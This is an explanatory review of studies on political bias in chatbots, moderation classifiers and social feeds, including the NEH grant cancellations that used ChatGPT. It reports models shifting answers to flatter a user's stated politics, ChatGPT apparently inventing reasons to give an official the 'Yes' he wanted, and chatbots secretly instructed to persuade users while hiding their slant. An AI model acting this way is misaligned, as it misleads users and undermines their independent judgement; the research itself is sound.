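People ask chatbots to write things more often than to vote on motions. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models for speeches, essays, press releases and social media posts on 107 political proposals. Combining each proposal with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative) produced 148,302 texts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated each text on a five-point scale from wholly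 in favour of the proposal to wholly against it.

The researchers compared the texts the models wrote from neutral prompts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology, in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

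Grok differed most from the others, particularly on migration, crime and gender. A score of 2 in this table means that every text fully supported the proposal, and −2 means that every text fully opposed it.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreign nationals immediately, even for minor offences | 1.43 | 0.63 |
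| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

The right-hand column shows an odd mix of positions. On average, the other five models supported a third legal gender, repealing the act that lets people change their legal gender, and life sentences for teenagers. This is probably because the "neutral" prompts were not entirely neutral. One asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which a helpful writer would take as a request to argue for it. No model opposed any proposal in most of its texts.

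So the models may have ended up in the middle partly because they argued for both left-wing and right-wing proposals. That is a kind of even-handedness, but it differs from holding moderate views or writing balanced texts. Grok's results are harder to explain this way, because it moved in the conservative direction on both gender proposals even though the two were politically opposed.

The comparison with parties also has a flaw: a chatbot that never took sides would appear closest to the parties that gave the mildest answers. The researchers scored each party as −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every proposal and a balanced text as 0, so a balanced text is 1 point away from a party that "agrees" and 2 points away from one that "completely agrees". This matters most for ChatGPT's model, whose texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok's were mostly neutral on only nine.

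A Danish test shows that a model's own positions don't predict which parties it will recommend. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes how a team gave a Danish election quiz to several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All of them landed at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats. The team then asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters, whose opinions came from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance far too often, and some models never put the Conservatives first. A test of the models' opinions alone would have missed this pattern, which harmed some right-wing parties and helped another.

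### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested several chatbots on political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. It reported that GPT-5.5, the main model in the free version of ChatGPT, gave only left-wing arguments 80 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43.3 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini was largely balanced.

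The Post had told the models to use no more than 30 words and to write for a 14- or 15-year-old. A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude with the same instructions, got similar results, and then removed the restrictions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-wing arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-wing arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
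| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0.0% |

The "fringe" questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would say no, so the same answer from a model does not show a lean toward the Democrats. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-wing answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-wing one.

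The criticism of the 80 percent figure is convincing, because the figure doesn't measure how many of ChatGPT's ordinary political answers are one-sided. But the Post's test is still useful, since people do sometimes ask for a one-sentence answer. Thirty words leave little room for a second argument, and when GPT-5.5 left one out, it was nearly always the right-wing one.

The leaning persisted in the longer answers. Under a stricter standard that counted any preference for the left's arguments, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to the mainstream questions leaned left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. Most of these answers also gave the right-wing arguments serious attention. Other AI models, including newer ones from the same two companies, scored the answers.

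### The developers' own tests

OpenAI published its own test in October 2025. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in several ways, from heated conservative to heated liberal. A model grades the answers for five faults: stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's anger, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent better than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models' answers stayed close to objective on calmly worded questions but became more slanted on heated ones, especially liberal ones.

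OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which is not about politics, so users can't tell from it how likely a political answer is to be slanted.

Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful and well argued. Anthropic rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 in 66 percent.

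Anthropic did not rank its own models first, which counts in its favour, and it published the test so others could run it. But both companies chose the questions, decided what counted as a fault and used their own models as graders. A model can pass Anthropic's test while leaning to one side whenever a user asks an open question, because the test mainly measures whether opposite requests get equal treatment.

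### Longer conversations

A chatbot might be careful in its first answer and take sides later. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tests for this with 20 role-play scenarios. In one, the model's city declares itself a sanctuary for immigrants and a friend says that they must protect their neighbours. Over each scenario's four stages, the model faces conflicting loyalties, then a deadline, and finally has to explain what it sacrificed. Three models score every reply for political values, and the researchers combine the scores into a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). One of the three judges is a version of Claude, which was also among the models tested.

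Seven of the eight models had average scores between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this could be chance. The pressure made the models take stronger stances. On a scale from 0 to 5, the strength of their stances rose from 3.1 for a direct question to 4.5 during the role-play. But the direction hardly changed, with an average shift of less than one point between the first stage and the last.

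Khetan and Khetan also checked the AI judges, which few researchers do, by having them score a clearly left-wing reply, a clearly right-wing one and a balanced one. The balanced reply should have scored 0, but it averaged 15.5, on the left-wing side. If a balanced reply really scores about 15, a model that scores 25 is only slightly to the left, and Grok is further right than its score suggests. One balanced reply is not enough to calculate a proper correction, but the same problem could affect every test that relies on AI judges, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Bruinsma and colleagues. It matters less when researchers use the same judges to compare two models.

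### Answers that depend on who asks

Language models tend to adjust their answers to the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to align with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving a neutral or objective view. If a model guesses the tester's politics and adjusts its answers to match, the test results partly reflect that guess.

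In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models on the political compass and on questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They had Democrats' and Republicans' answers to 1,540 of the Pew questions. With no information about the asker, every model leaned left. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70 to 77 percent of the time.

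The researchers then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat and asked for the model's view.

| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The conservative label moved all six models to the Republican side. By the researchers' main measure, its effect was about eight times that of the progressive label. Part of the difference arises because the models started near the Democrats and had little room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect another cause is that the models already treat the asker as left-leaning. When the researchers asked which answer the unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. In a separate test, 94 percent of the models'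 descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

A simpler explanation for the shift is that a model might treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't fully explain the shift, partly because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. That would also happen if every model simply imitated a typical Republican, since those that started further left would have further to move. The models' guesses about what the asker wanted are better evidence, although a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

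The experiment also gives some reason to think that the usual left lean is not just a result of models tailoring their answers to academics. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher changed little, as one would expect if they already answered as though to a researcher. But telling them that the asker was an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers only slightly to the right, less than a tenth as far as telling them that the asker was a conservative Republican. The left-leaning answers are therefore probably close to what users get when they don't reveal their politics.

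Real users may reveal their politics over months of conversation, and ChatGPT can draw on those earlier chats through its memory. Most tests leave memory out. A team at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested the effect of memory with 160 Americans in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Each person's own account received the same election questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

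CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is a very small shift. The related difference between answers with and without memory was roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT gave only two outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

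These results are preliminary, and they may understate personalisation, because a model can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. Even so, the effect is much smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found. One experiment used multiple-choice opinion questions, and the other used written answers about candidates and policies. Many users may also never have told ChatGPT anything about their politics. A one-sentence label probably shows how far a model's answers can shift, while the Princeton test is a better guide to how far ChatGPT's answers did shift for ordinary users that week.

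### Where is the middle?

A tester has to choose a reference point before saying that a chatbot leans left. For example, a hypothetical chatbot's answers on taxation might average 4 on a scale from 0 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right).

| Midpoint | Its position | Verdict on a chatbot at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The average voter | 4 | Neutral |
| Halfway between the two largest parties | 5.5 | Leans left |
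| The view of most economists | 3 | Leans right |
| The average voter in a neighbouring country | 2.5 | Leans right |

The chatbot's answers are the same in every row. Real tests also use different midpoints, though the midpoint often gets only a brief mention in their reports.

Public opinion is an attractive benchmark because it gives no party a special position. But it changes, so surveys go out of date. Törnberg and Schimmel, for example, had to compare models from 2026 with Americans' answers from 2017 to 2021. Public opinion also differs between countries, and most chatbot companies offer the same model in many of them. A chatbot that defends public health insurance may sound left-wing in Texas and unremarkable in Sweden. And where the public is wrong about a fact, a chatbot at the public's midpoint would be wrong too.

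Party positions are easier to look up, and they are what voters choose between. But a party can move the midpoint by changing its own position. Many Republicans used to criticise tariffs, and the party became much friendlier to them under Donald Trump. A model that kept giving the same arguments against tariffs would seem to have moved left. The number of parties also matters. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In Sweden, which has eight parties and is generally further left, they could not show that any model leaned towards any one party.

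Expert consensus works best as a standard for neutrality on questions of fact, such as whether the climate is warming. On these, taking a position halfway between the parties would make a chatbot less accurate. But experts can't settle whether the death penalty is just, and many disputes mix facts with values. A tester who uses expert opinion as the standard for every question will count the experts' own politics as neutral.

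The political compass uses a zero point that its creators set in 2001. Debevc and colleagues warn that there is no reason to think that point matches the average opinion of any country today.

Tests that compare opposite requests, like Anthropic's, don't need a point on a scale, but someone still has to decide which requests are true opposites. If one side of a pair is a mainstream view and the other an extreme one, an even-handed model should not treat them alike. The critic of the Post's test faced a similar choice and used public opinion to decide which questions deserved two sides.

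### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that most chatbots lean somewhat to the left of the American centre when given no information about the user. This lean appears in questionnaires, comparisons with poll answers, the public's ratings and role-play. These methods have different weaknesses, and unrelated errors would be unlikely to all point the same way. For example, AI judges may misplace the centre, but the multiple-choice tests and the public's ratings did not use AI judges.

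How strongly the models lean is much less certain. GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-wing answers from 16 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the instructions and the questions. Any single percentage for how biased ChatGPT is mostly reflects how the test was designed.

The evidence from Europe is weaker. The tests based on parliamentary votes, the Danish quiz and the Swedish texts all placed the models at the centre or to the left of it, but the parliamentary tests used old or small models, and the Swedish texts showed no significant preference for any party. Claims that chatbots favour a particular European party need better evidence, except where researchers have tested the chatbots' recommendations directly, as in Denmark.

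Rankings of companies are the least reliable results, and one year's ranking is a poor guide to the next year's. Americans rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning in 2025, but ChatGPT's model wrote the most balanced texts in Sweden in 2026. Americans rated xAI's models second most left-leaning, but a year later Grok was the most conservative of the six tested in Sweden. Differences in method may explain some of this, but the companies had also replaced or retuned their models in the meantime.

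## Do automated classifiers treat political content unequally?

Platforms and governments also use language models and simpler classifiers to label posts, articles and grants, and someone then acts on each label, often without reading the item. When one political side loses more posts or money than the other, its supporters tend to conclude that the software is biased against them, but the totals alone can't show whether they are right.

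### Two parties and one threshold

Suppose that the supporters of each of two invented parties, A and B, publish a total of 10,000 posts on a platform that bans false claims about how to vote. Party A's supporters break the rule in 2,000 posts and Party B's in 500. A classifier scores every post, and the platform removes all those that score 0.8 or more. For both parties, this removes 80 percent of the posts that break the rule (true positives) and 5 percent of the posts that don't (false positives).

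| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 2,000 | 500 |
| Posts that don't | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| True positives | 1,600 | 400 |
| False positives | 400 | 475 |
| **Total removed** | **2,000** | **875** |
| Share of removals that were mistakes | 20% | 54% |

Party A's supporters lose more than twice as many posts as Party B's, although the platform applies the same threshold to everyone and a post that follows the rule has the same one-in-twenty chance of removal on either side. Party B's supporters also have a complaint, because more than half of the posts they lose followed the rule. So few of their posts break it that even a small error rate on the rest leads to more wrongful removals than correct ones. Mathematicians have proved that an imperfect classifier generally can't equalise all of these measures when two groups break a rule at different rates.

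Now suppose that Party B's supporters often quote false claims to correct them, and that the classifier can't tell quoting from asserting. It removes 12 percent of their innocent posts instead of 5 percent, so 1,140 of its 1,540 removals from Party B are mistakes. The threshold is still 0.8 for everyone, but an innocent post from Party B is now more than twice as likely to be removed as one from Party A. Anyone who looked only at the totals would see the gap in removals between the parties shrink from 1,125 posts to 460, and might think the platform had become fairer.

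To detect unequal treatment, an investigator has to know which posts broke the rule, and people often disagree about that when the posts are political.

### Why did Twitter suspend more conservatives?

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. Twitter was much more likely to suspend the conservatives among them. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024) reports that Trump supporters were 4.4 times more likely to be suspended than Biden supporters. But Trump supporters also shared significantly more links to untrustworthy news sites.

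That finding would mean little if liberals had decided which sites were untrustworthy, so the researchers used ratings from politically balanced groups and from groups made up only of Republicans. Conservatives shared more links to low-quality sites by both standards. The researchers found similar patterns in other datasets covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where Mosleh is a professor, the difference in sharing could explain the difference in suspensions, so the suspensions are not evidence that the companies' policies were biased. In the table above, one rule likewise produces very different totals.

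The study does not show that Twitter was even-handed, though. Conservatives could have shared more misinformation and also been treated more harshly for the same behaviour. To rule that out, researchers would have to know why Twitter suspended each account, and compare conservatives and liberals who had done the same thing. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so a user who shared an accurate story from an unreliable site would count as sharing low-quality news.

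Reason, a libertarian magazine, contrasted the study with JD Vance's view that such disparities come from political bias. It also anticipated the objection that the result depends on what counts as misinformation. The Republican-only ratings address much of this objection, but perhaps not all of it, because Republicans who agree to rate news sites may trust different outlets than Republicans who post about politics every day.

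A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes instead of experts or ratings of whole sites. Community Notes is a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users attach corrections to individual posts. X displays a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Even by this standard, users flagged Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats'. However, some of the difference could come from which posts users choose to examine.

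Averages for a whole party also hide differences among its supporters. *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives* found the same link between conservatism and sharing misinformation, but it also found that liberals exposed to hardline liberal content saw more misinformation, while moderate conservatives exposed to liberal content received more factual information. The party a user supports is therefore only a rough guide to how often that user breaks a rule.

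### Labels that depend on the speaker

A more direct test for unequal treatment keeps the text the same and changes only the name attached to it. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) did this by having several language models label Austrian political statements. The models judged statements attributed to the Greens or the centre-left SPÖ more positively than statements with no party named, and judged those attributed to the centre-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ more negatively.

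The test was based on a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, who had people label the statements. Party names influenced the people too, but only the names of the Greens and the FPÖ, the parties furthest from the centre, while the models also reacted to the two more moderate parties. Replacing a model with human labellers would therefore reduce this problem without removing it. Labellers with different politics might cancel out some of one another's errors, whereas a single model repeats the same slant across every statement it labels.

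A party's name can help to interpret a vague statement, as with the parliamentary motions that Chen and colleagues tested, so it isn't always wrong for a label to depend on the speaker. The name is relevant to what policy the speaker supports, but not to how positive the wording is. Someone measuring how positive the wording is can delete party names before running the classifier, although vocabulary can still reveal the party.

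The Austrian results are in the same direction as Chen and colleagues', but both come from models that are now old. Training can also make a classifier treat sources differently. For example, Feng and colleagues' left-wing versions of RoBERTa were more lenient about false claims from left-wing outlets.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and public education. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued, and their lawsuits revealed that officials had used ChatGPT to help justify the cancellations. Judge Colleen McMahon set out the evidence in a 143-page ruling (McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

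In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. DEI usually refers to efforts to include groups that have faced exclusion or discrimination. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable".

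Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting unit, then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or grant administration before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

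Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". Court exhibits listed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, show that he submitted 1,162 descriptions and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No". Fortune (2026) quotes a longer version of the prompt, which has an extra sentence that only bans two stock phrases from the answer.

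Fox did not define DEI, and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. The words "at all" set a very low threshold, because a project needed only some connection with diversity and did not have to promote it. ChatGPT received a short description of each project but no part of the application, and had no option to answer "unclear".

McMahon gives many examples of the results.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering "Yes" |
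|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| A study of how plastics companies changed city building codes | It describes the industry's influence on officials |
| An edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
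| A pavilion for a whale skeleton at a whaling museum | It would create an inclusive experience |
| A documentary about the Colfax massacre of Black Americans | The event had a major effect on Black civil rights |

ChatGPT seems to have labelled the whaling museum as DEI, for example, because its description contained the word "inclusive". The reason given for the plastics study just summarises the project and adds "#DEI". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted a "Yes" and made up reasons to satisfy him. That is possible, but asking whether something relates "at all" to a broad, undefined idea would produce many false positives anyway.

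Comparing two of the grants is similar to the experiments with party names. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, because that project "focuses on veterans". The descriptions differed in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled. But McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT's explanation showed that it had flagged a grant only because the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group.

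Examples like these can't establish ChatGPT's error rate, and without a definition of DEI there is no correct answer to check its answers against. Officials disagreed about what the term covered. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that the Colfax documentary was DEI, because it focused on "a singular race", but Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, thought it was not. McDonald also testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not consider AI a suitable tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

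A more accurate classifier might not have saved many grants. The government labelled 1,057 grants as DEI and cancelled them, but its cancellation lists contained about 1,477, so around 420 grants lost their funding without the label. Only about 40 grants awarded under Biden survived, and Cavanaugh testified that no DEI grant could be on the list to keep. Roughly nine in ten of the unlabelled grants were therefore cancelled too.

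McDonald had asked DOGE to spare projects when the spreadsheet's explanation showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. He testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". A "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, and grants marked "No" had little protection. ChatGPT's answers may have served more to justify the cancellations than to choose between grants.

### The court's ruling

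In July 2025, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations. The government then produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of them about AI. After she ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more, including the evidence about keywords and ChatGPT.

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on 7 May 2026. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by cancelling grants because of their perceived viewpoint or their association with Biden. She held that it had also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. She also found that DOGE had no legal authority over NEH grants, because Congress had given that authority to the agency's chair.

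McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. Under her ruling, an agency that acts on a model's labels is as responsible for them as if its staff had written them.

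A better argument for the government was that elected leaders may decide what public money supports. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government exclude abortion from a family-planning programme it funded, and McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. The officials in *Rust* were carrying out a restriction that Congress had written. Here, though, Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including minority, rural and tribal cultures, and DOGE was penalising some of those subjects. It was also taking back grants already awarded.

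McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and a higher court could still reverse some or all of the ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, last updated in late August, lists the case as ongoing.

### A political criterion or an uneven classifier?

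The grants about Roman law and whales attract the most ridicule, but McMahon wrote, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." If Fox had defined DEI carefully and ChatGPT had applied the definition perfectly, the selection would have been more accurate but just as political. The Boston Pops recordings would have passed the test, but a project that really did promote diversity would still have failed it.

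The same would be true of a left-wing government that cancelled grants because they promoted nationalism. If it copied Fox's wording and asked whether each grant related "at all" to nationalism, it might well flag the Papers of George Washington, which DOGE kept. A better prompt could prevent that mistake, but people would still disagree about whether the government should cancel grants for that reason.

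Applying a neutral criterion unevenly is a different problem from using a political one. In the two-party example, supporters of both parties could accept the platform's rule, but its classifier misread Party B's corrections as false claims. Engineers can find such a fault by measuring error rates separately for each side, and they can try to fix it with better training examples. Measuring error rates would not expose a political criterion, because a classifier that identified DEI grants perfectly would make no errors. To find a political criterion, someone has to read it and ask who chose it and why, as Evans and Koulish did with the points ICE assigned for a date of entry.

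Critics of content moderation often complain both that platforms punish conservatives more harshly for the same behaviour and that "misinformation" is a political category to begin with. The Republicans' ratings in Mosleh and colleagues' study are good evidence against the idea that the category merely reflects liberal opinion, but the study does not settle whether the punishment is unequal.

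## Does a tilted tool change what people decide?

A political leaning in a tool matters only if it changes what people think or do. DOGE could cancel grants based on ChatGPT's labels, and Hausman found that ICE officers rarely rejected a recommendation to detain. A voter who consults a chatbot has no supervisor to satisfy and can ignore the answer. Researchers have tested whether such tools sway people by giving them slanted chatbots, writing assistants and social media feeds and measuring their opinions afterwards.

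### Advice from a covertly partisan chatbot

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly gave each of them one of three versions of GPT-3.5. The software added a hidden instruction to every message, telling one version to respond "as a radical right US Republican", another as a radical left Democrat, and the third as a neutral citizen. The instructions also told the partisan versions which side to take and banned words such as "Republican" and "liberal" that would give them away. Participants knew only that they would be using an AI language model.

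In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed them with the chatbot, then gave their opinions again. Conservatives tend to support one of the topics (such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to dissolve) and liberals the other (such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900). Most participants used the chatbot like a search engine, and about four in five began by asking what the topic was.

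Compared with the neutral version, the conservative one moved Democrats to the right on both kinds of topic. The liberal one moved Republicans to the left on the conservative topics but had no clear effect on the liberal topics, because the neutral version had already moved members of both parties to the left on those. The neutral version had this effect even though it was instructed to take a neutral stance.

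In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They proposed a split, asked the chatbot for feedback and then made a final decision. The table shows the change in each service's share of the total, in percentage points, after people talked to a chatbot that leaned toward the opposing political side.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
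|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes went in the direction of the chatbot's slant, but only four differed clearly from the changes people made after talking to the neutral version. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different themes. For example, the conservative version talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

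Noticing the slant didn't seem to protect people from it. About 54 percent of those who used a partisan version said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and their opinions shifted about as much as everyone else's. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest protective effect.

Fisher and colleagues are more hopeful that knowing about AI protects people from its influence, but their evidence is thin. It rests mainly on one result, for Democrats discussing conservative topics, and on participants' own estimates of how much they knew about AI. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found no such protection. In their experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position, whether or not they were familiar with language models.

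People may be easy to persuade about the Lacey Act because they have never thought about it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used a more familiar subject, defence spending. A chatbot that argued for more spending in terms of economic stability and national strength raised support for it, but some users whose values clashed with the message became less supportive.

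A chatbot may not need a hidden instruction to influence voters. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), American voters talked to ordinary models that favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump without being told to. Trump supporters tended to become less supportive of him when the pro-Biden slant was subtle. This is a correlation, so other differences between the conversations could explain it.

### Suggestions inside the user's own text

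A writing assistant can influence people who never ask for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions argued for one side. The assistant changed the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

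*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, and people's views again moved towards the assistant's. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the second experiment compared people's views with their views from weeks earlier, which makes it more likely that the views themselves had changed.

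The same arguments had less effect when presented as a plain list, so part of the influence must come from encountering them while writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could work. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but they spent their time judging the assistant's ideas, which all came from one side. A person could therefore approve every sentence and still leave their own best objection out of the essay.

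Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that in Williams-Ceci's experiments, people's views shifted just as much when the researchers explained the assistant's bias, whether before or after the task. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, found that a general warning before a conversation with a chatbot helped protect people from being persuaded. The results may differ because people can discount someone else's argument more easily than one they have put in their own essay.

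The slant can also reach people who never used the assistant. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), British participants disliked the idea of AI distorting their political opinions, but they accepted text that distorted them and did not correct it when given the chance. Readers then found the AI-assisted writing more persuasive, especially when the distortion was larger.

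### X's ranked feed

Social media feeds also have settings that somebody chose. In 2023, X let users switch between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which added posts from other accounts and reordered everything. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished the study. About three-quarters of the users had been on the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

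The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
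| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the algorithm on did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

The algorithmic feed contained somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological one (17 percent compared with 15) and far fewer from news organisations (11 percent compared with 27). It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off did so little partly because users keep following the accounts they found through it. This might also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which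 only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The researchers also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so the experiment doesn't directly show how long the new opinions last.

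The experiment also doesn't show that X tuned the feed to help conservatives. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so the slant could be a side effect of promoting whatever gets a reaction.

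### Open argument and covert leaning

A chatbot that argues openly can move people much further, at least at first. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The average effect was about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

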